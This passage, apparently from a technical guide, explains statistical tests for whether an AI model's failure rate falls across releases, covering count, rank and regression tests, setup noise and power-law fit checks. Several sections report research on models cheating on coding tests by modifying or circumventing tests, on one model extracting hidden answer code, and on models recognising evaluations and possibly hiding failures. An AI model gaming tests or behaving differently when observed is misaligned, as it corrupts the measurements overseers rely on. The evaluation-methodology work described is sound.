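Suppose three releases with equal exposure failed 3, 1 and 0 times, so S is 5. If the failure rate is constant, each of the four failures is equally likely to fall in any of the three releases, which gives 3⁴ = 81 equally likely arrangements. One arrangement gives S = 4 (all four failures in the first release) and four give S = 5, so the exact p-value is 5/81, or 0.062. The normal approximation gives 0.033 and would wrongly reject a constant rate at the 5% level. For the larger example the two p-values are close, at 0.0053 for the exact test and 0.0046 for the approximation.

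For two releases with equal exposure, the exact test is the coin-tossing calculation that gave a p-value of 0.20 for 20 failures against 14. It can reject a constant rate with as few as five failures, if all five occur in the earlier release (p = 1/32).

The table shows the total number of failures across all releases that the test needs for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level. These totals are for equal exposures and come from the normal approximation.

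| Releases | Rate falls 10% per release | Rate falls 20% per release | Rate falls 30% per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,230 | 500 | 190 |
| 3 | 840 | 190 | 73 |
| 4 | 450 | 99 | 39 |
| 5 | 280 | 62 | 24 |
| 6 | 190 | 43 | 17 |

Extra releases make a trend easier to detect because the total fall from first to last is larger. Even so, an evaluation that finds a dozen failures per release cannot detect an improvement of 10% per release. When a test fails to reject the null hypothesis, EPA's standard procedure includes checking whether the sample was large enough. In its example, 12 of 92 readings from a possibly contaminated area exceeded the limit for dioxin, compared with 10 of 80 from a reference area. The test finds no significant difference, but a sample size calculation shows that each area needed 191 readings, so the samples were too small. An analyst who finds no trend across releases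 should do the same calculation before reporting that nothing improved.

All these figures assume that Poisson or binomial variation is the only source of noise. Differences in prompts, scoring or test setup between releases add more noise, which makes the p-values from the count test too small.

### Ranking the releases

If a published comparison gives only a score for each release, the analyst can use only the values and their order. The Mann-Kendall test compares every pair of releases. According to EarthSoft's *Mann-Kendall Tests*, a help page for environmental data software, each pair scores +1 if the later value is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal, and the test statistic is the sum of these scores.

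Reliability engineers call the same pair counting Mann's reverse arrangements test, which dates from 1945. *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis* (Tsang, 2012) describes its use on the gaps between successive failures of one system. For AI releases, the test compares the failure rates of the releases instead of these gaps.

Four releases make six pairs. In the sequence 20, 14, 11, 7, the later value is lower in all six, so the sum is −6, the lowest possible. As in the permutation test on gaps, the p-value is the share of possible orders with a sum at least this low. Only one of the 4! = 24 orders decreases at every step, so the one-sided p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

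By the same argument, the smallest possible p-value with K releases is 1/K!, which the test gives when every release improves on the one before. If exactly one pair of releases is in the wrong order, the two must be consecutive. There are K − 1 such pairs, so K orders are at least as favourable as the observed one, counting the unbroken improvement. The p-value is then K/K! = 1/(K − 1)!, the same as for an unbroken improvement over K − 1 releases.

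| Releases | Every pair in order | One pair reversed | Two pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.028 |

A one-sided test needs at least four releases to reach the 5% level, however large the improvement, and with exactly four, each release must improve on the one before. A two-sided test doubles the p-value, so it needs at least five. A bad final release can cause several reversals, because it is out of order with every earlier release that did better. In the sequence 14, 11, 7, 20, where lower is better, the last release reverses three of the six pairs, and the one-sided p-value is 0.63. Combining the sequences of several developers is one way to lower the minimum.

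The p-values should come from a table of exact probabilities. Tsang reports that Mann's statistic is approximately normal with ten or more observations, and EarthSoft's software uses tabulated probabilities for fewer than ten. The review also describes a later version of the test that always uses the normal approximation. For four releases in perfect order, that version gives a p-value of 0.021, half the correct value. For three, it gives 0.06 instead of the correct 0.17.

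Rounding can remove most of the evidence for a trend. If a developer publishes failure rates to the nearest whole percentage point, the example becomes 2%, 1%, 1%, 1%. Only the position of the 2% matters, and it comes first in one of the four possible orders, so the p-value rises from 0.042 to 0.25. EPA warns that ties reduce the power of another rank test, the Wilcoxon rank sum test, and advises recording results precisely enough to avoid them.

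The limit of 1/K! also assumes that every release's measurement is equally noisy. Suppose the first evaluation was much smaller than the other three. By chance, its rate will usually be the highest or the lowest of the four, with about equal probability. The other three will be in order one time in six, so an unchanging model produces a perfect sequence about one time in 12 instead of one in 24.

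Cumulative rates are unsuitable for a rank test, although engineers often plot them and NIST's *Duane plots*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, explains how to draw the best straight line through the points. Each cumulative rate includes all the earlier failures, which smooths out reversals. If the middle two counts in the example change places, giving 20, 11, 14 and 7, the third release is worse than the second, but the cumulative rates still fall at every release, from 20 to 15.5, 15 and 13 per thousand. With normally distributed noise and no real trend, four cumulative averages fall at every step one time in eight, three times as often as four separate rates.

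### Why the two p-values differ

The count test gives a p-value of 0.005 and the rank test gives 0.042 for the same four releases because they treat different things as the independent observations. The count test uses 52 failures, each of which could have fallen in any release, and the Poisson distribution determines how much the counts should vary by chance. The rank test uses four observations, one per release, and no information about how precise they are.

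The rank test uses only the order of the counts, so it gives a p-value of 0.042 both for counts of 200, 140, 110 and 70 and for counts of 20, 19, 18 and 17. The count test gives z = −8.2 for the first set, which is overwhelming evidence against a constant rate, but z = −0.52 and a p-value of 0.30 for the second. The rank test therefore isn't always the more cautious of the two, and an analyst who has counts shouldn't switch to it after the count test finds no trend.

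The tests also have different null hypotheses. A small p-value from the count test means that counts like these would be unlikely if the failure rate were constant, but it doesn't show that development caused the change. If failure rates vary between releases because each evaluation used slightly different prompts or because retraining has unpredictable side effects, the count test will reject a constant rate too often, and more failures will make this worse. The rank test allows for such variation if it is independent from one release to the next, because its null hypothesis is only that the order of the releases doesn't matter.

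That protection greatly reduces statistical power. If the true rates fall by 28% per release from 20 per thousand, as in the best fit to the example, the count test detects the trend at the 5% level about 83% of the time. The rank test detects it only when all four counts are in perfect order, which happens a little over one time in three.

In a Department of Defense example based on aircraft data, an aircraft was inspected every 20 flight hours, and the first five intervals produced 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures. The count test gives z = −2.02 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. The rank test gives 0.24, because the later interval had more failures in three of the ten pairs. Whether this is evidence of growth depends on whether the 49 failures were independent, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

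### Regression on release number

Many analysts would fit a least-squares line to the logarithm of the failure rate against release number and test whether its slope is zero. This also works for scores without exposures. The test uses the size of each change, which the rank test ignores, and estimates the noise from the scatter around the line instead of assuming Poisson variation. With only a few releases, that estimate is unreliable, because fitting the line to K points leaves K − 2 degrees of freedom for the noise. With two releases, the line passes through both points and the slope cannot be tested.

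The table shows how large the t statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) must be to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and what share of the variation in the log rates the line must then account for.

| Releases | Degrees of freedom | Critical t | Variation the line must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 90% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | 77% |
| 6 | 4 | 2.78 | 66% |

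The first three releases in the example had 20, 14 and 11 failures, which lie close to a line that falls by 26% per release. The t statistic is −9.0, but the trend is still not significant.

The regression on all four releases has a slope of −0.339, which is a fall of 29% per release, close to the 28% from the counts. The standard error is 0.028, so t is −12.3 and the two-sided p-value is 0.007. The 95% interval for the fall per release is 20% to 37%, much narrower than the 8% to 44% from the counts.

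The narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate. A Poisson count of 7 has a relative error of nearly 40%, and even a count of 20 has one of 22%, yet the four points lie within about 7% of the fitted line. Poisson variation alone would scatter them more widely than this about 96% of the time. The regression doesn't use the number of failures behind each rate, so its interval is narrow because the points happened to line up. The large critical values allow for such chance alignments on average over many datasets, but an analyst who has the counts can see that one occurred here.

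Exchanging the middle two counts shows how fragile the result is. The p-values in the table are all one-sided.

| Test | Counts 20, 14, 11, 7 | Counts 20, 11, 14, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count test | z = −2.60, p = 0.005 | z = −2.23, p = 0.013 |
| Mann-Kendall | p = 0.042 | p = 0.17 |
| Regression of log rate | t = −12.3, p = 0.003 | t = −2.3, p = 0.07 |

The regression had the smallest p-value of the three but is no longer significant, even though its estimated improvement only falls from 29% to 25% per release. The count test changes least because it assumes Poisson noise instead of estimating the noise from the four points.

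Regression on log failure rates has two further weaknesses. The logarithm is undefined for a release with no failures, and the usual remedy of adding half a failure to each count can change the slope considerably when the counts are small. Ordinary least squares also gives every release the same weight, so a rate based on 7 failures counts as much as one based on 700. Fitting the trend directly to the counts, the method used for the 28% estimate, avoids both problems.

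### Matching the test to the data

The suitable test depends on the form of the record. The last column gives the smallest number of releases at which a one-sided test can reach the 5% level.

| What the record contains | Suitable test | Fewest releases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure positions in one long run, with fixes throughout | Laplace or MIL-HDBK-189 on the positions | Not applicable |
| Failure positions in frozen releases | Add up the failures in each release, then use the count test | 2 |
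| Failure count and exposure per release | Count test, in its exact form if any release has fewer than about five failures | 2 |
| Failed episodes out of a known number, with rates above about 10% | Cochran-Armitage | 2 |
| One rate or score per release, without a denominator | Mann-Kendall with exact probabilities | 4 |
| One rate or score per release, with a straight-line trend on the log scale expected in advance | Regression on release number, with K − 2 degrees of freedom | 3, if the points lie almost exactly on a line |
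| Cumulative failures and cumulative exposure after each release | Subtract to recover each release's count and exposure, then use the count test | 2 |

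## Allowing for noise from prompts, scoring and test setup

The count test's p-value of 0.005 for releases with 20, 14, 11 and 7 failures allows only for sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Differences in prompts, scoring or test setup cause between-release noise, which running more episodes does not reduce.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured sampling noise in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They tested three models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and returns the results. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's output. Averaging several runs per task reduces this variation.

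Averaging over episodes does not reduce noise that all the episodes of an evaluation share. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the configuration of the test machines alone can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. If the machines were short of memory when a release was evaluated, the same shortage would affect another thousand episodes run on them.

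Repeated runs of the same prompt are only partly independent. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) warns that dependence can leave 2,000 observations with far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 20 times each, and outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the failure count is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times larger than for independent runs, so the 2,000 runs carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. The evaluator would need more prompts, rather than more repeats, to fix this. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two existing remedies: standard errors that treat each group of related items as a cluster, and multilevel models that estimate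 the variation at each level.

### A variance with two parts

Let μ be the number of failures expected from a release under an average test setup. The setup the evaluator actually used multiplies μ by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation c, so a c of 0.3 means that the setup typically shifts the measured rate by about 30% in either direction. The count varies around the shifted mean as a Poisson count, which contributes a variance of μ. The shifted mean itself has a variance of (cμ)². Adding the two gives

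variance = μ + c²μ².

The overdispersion factor φ is the actual variance divided by the variance a Poisson count would have:

φ = 1 + c²μ.

(If the random factor follows a gamma distribution, the count has what statisticians call a negative binomial distribution, which most statistical software can fit.)

Because φ grows with the expected count, between-release noise matters little when failures are few. It contributes as much variance as counting noise when μ = 1/c², which is 100 failures at c = 0.1, about 11 at c = 0.3 and 4 at c = 0.5. Above that count, most of the uncertainty in a release's failure rate comes from the setup.

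If the releases have equal exposure, the variance of the trend test statistic grows by a factor of φ, so the only change the test needs is to divide z by √φ. The average count in the example is 13, which gives the following results.

| c | φ | Corrected z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2.60 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −2.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 1.52 | −2.11 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 | −1.77 | 0.039 |
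| 0.5 | 4.25 | −1.26 | 0.10 |

The evidence of improvement stops being significant at the 5% level when c reaches about 0.34.

If exposures differ, φ also differs between releases, so the analyst has to sum the variance release by release. The variance of the statistic is the sum of μᵢ(1 + c²μᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)², where μᵢ is the number of failures expected from release i under a constant rate. When the fourth evaluation ran for 5,000 episodes and found 35 failures, the uncorrected z strengthened from −2.60 to −4.00. At c = 0.3, it strengthened only from −1.77 to −2.32.

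### False alarms grow with the number of episodes

The table shows how often an uncorrected one-sided test at the 5% level reports improvement when the true failure rate is constant and only the setup varies.

| Expected failures per release | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| 130 | 14% | 25% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,300 | 33% | 41% | 44% | 46% |

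At c = 0.3, collecting ten times as many episodes raises the one-sided test's false-alarm rate from 13% to 32%. The rate approaches 50% as episodes accumulate, because eventually every difference in setup becomes statistically significant, and half of those differences point towards improvement. The false-alarm rate of a two-sided test approaches 100%. At c = 0.3, it is 18% with 13 expected failures per release and 58% with 130.

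The corrected test avoids these false alarms, but extra episodes then add little evidence. With ten times the exposure and counts of 200, 140, 110 and 70, the uncorrected z was −8.2. The corrected z with c = 0.3 was −2.31, and more testing at the same rates could not bring it below −2.41.

This limits how small an improvement a series can reveal. At c = 0.3, with unlimited episodes, one setup per release and c known exactly, four releases give 80% statistical power only if the failure rate falls by at least 28% per release. The minimum fall is 41% with three releases and 16% with six. The earlier calculation that four releases and 450 failures can detect a fall of 10% per release holds only if c is close to zero.

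### How much one model's failure rate moves

Studies that test one model under several setups give evidence on the size of c. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the unit tests contradicted the written specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The study compared four prompts on 103 programming problems. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to implement the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

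With the two looser prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the unaltered problems, so an evaluator who checked only those scores would have missed the effect. The effect was smaller on 349 software-repair tasks, where a looser prompt raised the cheating rate from 54% to 66% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 55% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

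These rates are far higher than the failure rates most developers track, and a rate of 54% cannot double. To apply the results to rarer failures, one can use odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recommends this scale because going from 1% to 2% and going from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds. For rare failures, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates. If two setups give rates that differ by a factor R, their standard deviation divided by their mean is √2(R − 1)/(R + 1), a rough estimate of c.

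| Change to the evaluation in *ImpossibleBench* | Model | Cheating rate | Odds ratio | Implied c for rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt, software repair | GPT-5 | 54% to 66% | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Looser prompt, software repair | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% to 55% | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Several submissions with feedback, software repair | Average of all models | 33% to 38% | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| Loosest prompt instead of strictest, programming problems | o3 | 33% to over 85% | over 11 | over 1 |

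The conversion assumes that a change of prompt has the same effect on the odds whether failures are common or rare, which nobody has shown for these models. Each estimate also comes from only two setups. The difference for Claude Opus 4.1 is not much larger than its standard error, which is roughly 4 points if the two runs are independent, so some of that 0.14 may be sampling noise.

The wording of an instruction seems to matter more than its format. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, independently varied 12 features of 11 test scenarios across 23 models and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were strategic: they changed what a scheming model would stand to gain or lose, such as whether a human would review its actions. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date of the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text. Strategic features accounted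 for slightly over half of what the 12 features explained, and the rest came from features that the theory of scheming does not address. Telling the model not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, or how independently to act, had some of the largest effects, while changing the name of the tag around the model's reasoning had almost no effect.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how rewording a prompt without changing the instruction affects success rates. For each task they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They tested 15 models on GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing and other tools, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They measured prompt robustness as the success rate on the paraphrases divided by the success rate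 on the original wording, capped at 1. This measure varied more between models than their other robustness measures did. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead to a different search.

Their measure doesn't translate directly into c. It pools the five paraphrases, so it shows the average loss rather than the spread between paraphrases, and the cap hides any gains. It is also based on success rates, and a small drop in success can mean a large relative rise in failure. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 85%, its robustness score is 0.94, but its failure rate has risen by half.

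Evidence on how scaffolds affect results is mixed. In a February 2026 note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, compared the capability of models in its own default scaffolds with their capability in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. Neither tool did better than the defaults for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Zhong and colleagues found that scaffolds with more tools raised the cheating rate on software-repair tasks, and did so for most models on the programming problems.

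A c between 0.1 and 0.4 is therefore plausible when the setup changes modestly between releases, and c can exceed 1 when the instructions change how the model interprets its task. None of these studies measured c for a rare failure over a set of interchangeable prompts, so the 0.3 in the examples is a working assumption. A developer needs to measure c on its own tests before relying on the corrected p-value.

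### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much scoring can affect a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows the time horizon estimate under three ways of scoring the cheating attempts.

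| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, while the interval around the first spans a factor of 8. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length.

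Changing how cheating is scored has little effect on a release that seldom cheats and a large effect on one that cheats often. It can therefore change the direction of a trend, so the resulting difference should not be treated as random noise. The analyst should apply one scoring rule to every release, then repeat the whole trend test under each other defensible rule and report all the results.

If the developer is counting cheating itself as the failure, the measured rate depends on how much of it the grader catches. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to flag cheating in transcripts where every attempt was known to be a cheat. On the software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% of the attempts and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 as the grader between two releases would see the measured rate rise by about a third even if the tested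 model had not changed. Both graders caught 86–89% on the simpler programming problems, so a check on easy cases would not have revealed the difference.

### Noise that runs in one direction

Dividing by √φ assumes that the noise is independent between releases and as likely to raise a release's failure rate as to lower it. This assumption fails if graders improve with each release or models get better at recognising tests.

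Järviniemi and colleagues looked for models that remarked, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the newest Claude models did so most often. Conflicts between the model's goals and humans' goals made such remarks more likely, but at most doubled the odds. There is less evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. One reasoning tag that appears often in published alignment tests had a small effect on the most capable group of models, consistent with researchers' suspicion that models have learned to act differently when they see it.

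In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that developers would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since they might have learned to evade detection. Whatever the value of c, a falling failure count could likewise mean that models fail less or that they hide their failures better.

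The choice of prompts can also create a trend. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour in their first scenarios and had to revise them until some appeared. They point out that if researchers tune a scenario until a model misbehaves and then change something, the rate will tend to fall whatever they change, because the tuning partly selected for chance results. The same can happen in a series of releases if the developer tunes the suite on the first one. Suppose wording affects each release differently, with c = 0.3, and the developer writes five versions of the suite and keeps the one on which the first release fails most. That version overstates the first release's rate by about 35% on average, so the next release will appear to improve by about 26% even if it is no better. To limit the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues judged their revisions on randomly chosen models and randomly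 chosen versions of each scenario. A developer can limit it by tuning the suite on several releases at once, or on a model outside the series.

### Why the releases cannot supply c

We cannot estimate c from the releases themselves with only one measurement per release, because each count depends on the product of the release's true rate and the noise in its setup. Four different true rates with no noise fit the counts 20, 14, 11 and 7 perfectly, but so does a constant rate with enough noise.

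The analyst can separate the trend from the noise only by assuming a shape for the trend and treating the scatter around it as noise. Suppose the counts are 30, 8, 7 and 7. If the analyst assumes that the rate falls by the same percentage at each release, the fitted values are 25.6, 14.2, 7.9 and 4.4. The counts scatter around these values more than Poisson counts would, which gives a φ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.35. If the analyst instead assumes one large fix after the first release, the only scatter left is among 8, 7 and 7, which is so small that the estimate of c is zero.

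Even a correct assumption about the trend's shape does little to show how much noise the test setup added. The counts 20, 14, 11 and 7 lie so close to a constant percentage fall that the scatter gives a φ of 0.04, less than Poisson noise alone should produce. But with four points and two fitted quantities, a fit this close is only about twice as likely if c is 0 as if c is 0.3, so it doesn't establish that the test setup added no noise.

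### Measuring c by rerunning one release

Estimating this noise requires repeated measurements of one unchanged release. The developer writes several prompt sets that all seem reasonable tests of the same behaviour and runs the release on each. If graders or test machines also changed between releases, they should vary across the reruns too, or the estimate will leave out the noise they add.

Suppose the first release goes through 1,000 episodes on each of five prompt sets and fails 12, 17, 20, 23 and 33 times. The mean m is 21 and the sample variance s² is 61.5. Setting the variance equal to μ + c²μ² and solving gives

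c² = (s² − m) / m² = (61.5 − 21) / 441 = 0.092,

so c is about 0.30. (If s² is smaller than m, the estimate is zero.) Poisson noise alone would scatter five counts this widely about 2% of the time. Using this c in the four-release example gives a corrected z of −1.76.

That value treats c as known, but c was estimated from only five numbers. Comparing −1.76 with a t distribution on 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of prompt sets, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08 instead of 0.04. This is slightly too cautious, since the Poisson part of the variance doesn't need to be estimated. A rough 90% interval for c runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the p-value for the trend would rise from 0.007 to 0.21 across that range. With twenty prompt sets and the same average scatter, the interval would narrow to about 0.2 to 0.5. The reruns also need enough failures, because with two expected failures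 per set and c = 0.3, φ is only 1.18, which is too close to 1 to detect with a handful of sets.

Using several prompt sets also reduces the noise itself. If a release's episodes are split equally over k sets and the noise is independent from set to set, φ falls to 1 + c²μ/k, where μ is still the expected total. If each release in the example had been run for 200 episodes on each of five sets instead of 1,000 on one, φ at c = 0.3 would be 1.23, and the same counts would give a p-value of 0.010 instead of 0.039. Splitting episodes over prompt sets does not reduce noise from a grader or scaffold that all the sets share.

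The estimate above assumes that every release faces a different prompt set. If all releases run on the same sets, any effect a set has on all of them cancels out, and only effects that differ between releases remain as noise. To measure this noise, the developer runs a second release on the same five sets. Suppose it fails 10, 10, 17, 12 and 24 times, for a total of 73, compared with 105 for the first release. The first release's failure rate nearly tripled from the easiest set to the hardest, but the second release did better on every set, and the improvement varied between sets no more than Poisson noise would explain. The uncorrected count test on the two totals is then reasonable, and it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.008.

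The effects of prompts and test setup may not cancel when models are compared, because the same change can affect models differently. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software-repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Järviniemi and colleagues found that irrelevant text increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Releases from one developer probably differ less in their responses than models from different developers, but a change of training method could also make them respond differently.

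### When the suite changes between releases

Improvements to a test suite can change a model's score for reasons unrelated to the model. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, changed the tasks' limits on time, processors and memory, repaired some tasks and removed those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results under two versions that use the same method, the current one with more tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose across the models when they removed the faulty tasks.

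If the test suite changes between releases, the developer can correct for this by running the older releases on the new suite. Rerunning just one of them and rescaling the rest takes fewer runs but is much less precise. Suppose the second release failed 14 times in 1,000 episodes on the old suite and fails 21 times on the new one. The new suite looks 1.5 times as hard, but that ratio has a relative error of about 35%, and rescaling by it adds the same error to every older release. With three to six releases, the developer can usually afford to rerun them all. If only the grader changed, the developer can instead have the new grader score the stored transcripts of every release.

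If the older model is no longer available, an outside analyst can still compare models tested on the same version of the suite. The change in score between versions reflects changes in both the model and the test, so the analyst should leave it out of the trend test.

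## Checking whether a power law fits: the Cramér-von Mises and chi-square tests

A trend test can support the claim that failures have become rarer, but estimating the current failure rate or forecasting with a power law also requires the curve to have the right shape. To check the shape, the Department of Defense handbook uses the Cramér-von Mises test when the analyst knows the exact failure positions and a chi-square test when the analyst has only failure counts. In both tests, a small p-value is evidence against the power law.

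### The Cramér-von Mises test step by step

If the power law is right, raising each scaled position T/τ to the power β spreads the positions evenly between 0 and 1, apart from random variation, as in the calculation of the interval for β. The test estimates β, transforms the positions this way and measures how uneven they are.

The analyst first estimates β with the bias correction, which gives b = (n − 1) / Σ ln(τ/Tᵢ), then raises each Tᵢ/τ to the power b and compares the results with n evenly spaced values. For five failures these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the midpoints of five equal slices. The statistic adds up the squared differences:

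C² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (Tᵢ/τ)^b − (2i − 1)/(2n) ]².

The term 1/(12n) is the smallest value C² can take, because n separate points cannot match a continuous spread exactly. With five failures, the minimum is 0.017.

The table shows the calculations for two logs of 100 units each. The first is the five-failure log for which neither trend test rejected a constant rate. The second, invented for comparison, has four failures before unit 50 and one after, as might happen if the developer made one large fix at unit 50 and no other changes.

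| Failure | Even spacing | Position, first log | Straightened | Position, one-fix log | Straightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.19 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 11 | 0.32 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.49 | 33 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 47 | 0.68 | 45 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 80 | 0.89 | 90 | 0.93 |
| b | | | 0.51 | | 0.65 |
| C² | | | 0.026 | | 0.040 |

The bias correction makes a difference at this size. With the uncorrected exponent of 0.64, the first log would score 0.037 instead of 0.026.

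If testing stopped at a failure instead of at a fixed exposure, the same adjustment applies as in the trend tests. For the first log, the adjusted C² is 0.049, based on four failures.

### Why the critical values must come from Crow's table

Textbook critical values for the Cramér-von Mises statistic apply only when the analyst specified the whole curve before seeing the data. Jäntschi (2025) computed these values with great precision in *Small Samples’ Permille Cramér–Von Mises Statistic Critical Values for Continuous Distributions*. For five observations, the 5% value is 0.447.

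The analyst estimates the exponent from the log being tested, which brings the straightened positions closer to even spacing than the true exponent would. For the first log, the statistic is 0.182 if the analyst fixes the exponent at 1 in advance, which makes this a test of a constant rate, but only 0.026 if the analyst estimates the exponent from the same five failures. The critical value must therefore be lower when the exponent is estimated.

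In 1974 Crow published a table of critical values that accounts for the exponent being estimated. Clark (1977), in *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for a Class of Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, found some of these values inaccurate because Crow's simulations were too small, and recomputed the table from 150,000 simulated logs at each number of failures. The recomputed table is still usually called Crow's table, and its values for small logs are below. The power law fails the test if C² exceeds the value shown.

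| Failures | Smallest possible C² | 20% level | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.138 | 0.162 | 0.175 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.121 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.191 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.199 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.123 | 0.162 | 0.204 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.208 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.32 |
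| 9 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.32 |

The values barely change after that, and the 5% value for 100 failures is 0.220. Wheeler (1990) computed a separate set for NASA in *Reliability Growth Modeling Analysis of the Space Shuttle Main Engines*, which agrees with Clark's 5% column to within 0.004 for logs of this size.

The threshold for five failures in a general table, 0.447, is more than twice the correct value. Wheeler's 0.1% value for five failures is 0.421, so a test that uses 0.447 and is meant to reject a true power law one time in twenty would do so about one time in a thousand, and would hardly ever reject a false one.

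For most models, correcting the general table would not be enough. Can, Khmaladze and Laeven (2026) explain in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* that once an analyst estimates a model's parameters, the distribution of the usual test process depends on the chosen family of curves and on the unknown true parameter values, so no single table works for every case. They transform the process into a standard one, but their theory applies as the number of events grows large and does not guarantee that the method works for five.

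The power law avoids half of the problem because one table covers every value of β. Raising every scaled position to the same power changes the estimate of β by exactly enough to keep C² the same. For the same reason, C² doesn't measure whether the system improved. A log with failures at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 shows no improvement, but it scores 0.025, slightly better than the log whose failures became rarer.

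### Logs that pass although the curve is wrong

The first log's statistic of 0.026 is far below the 5% critical value of 0.199 and even the 20% value of 0.121, so the test gives no reason to doubt a power law. The one-fix log also passes easily, at 0.040. In Clark's simulations, logs of five failures that followed a power law scored 0.089 on average, so the log written to imitate a single fix fits a power law more closely than the average log that follows one.

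The choice between the two descriptions affects the estimate a developer would publish. Under the power law, the one-fix log has an exponent of 0.81 and a current failure intensity of about 4 per 100 units. If there was one fix at unit 50, the best estimate is the rate since then, one failure in 50 units, or 2 per 100. The test gives no basis for choosing between these figures.

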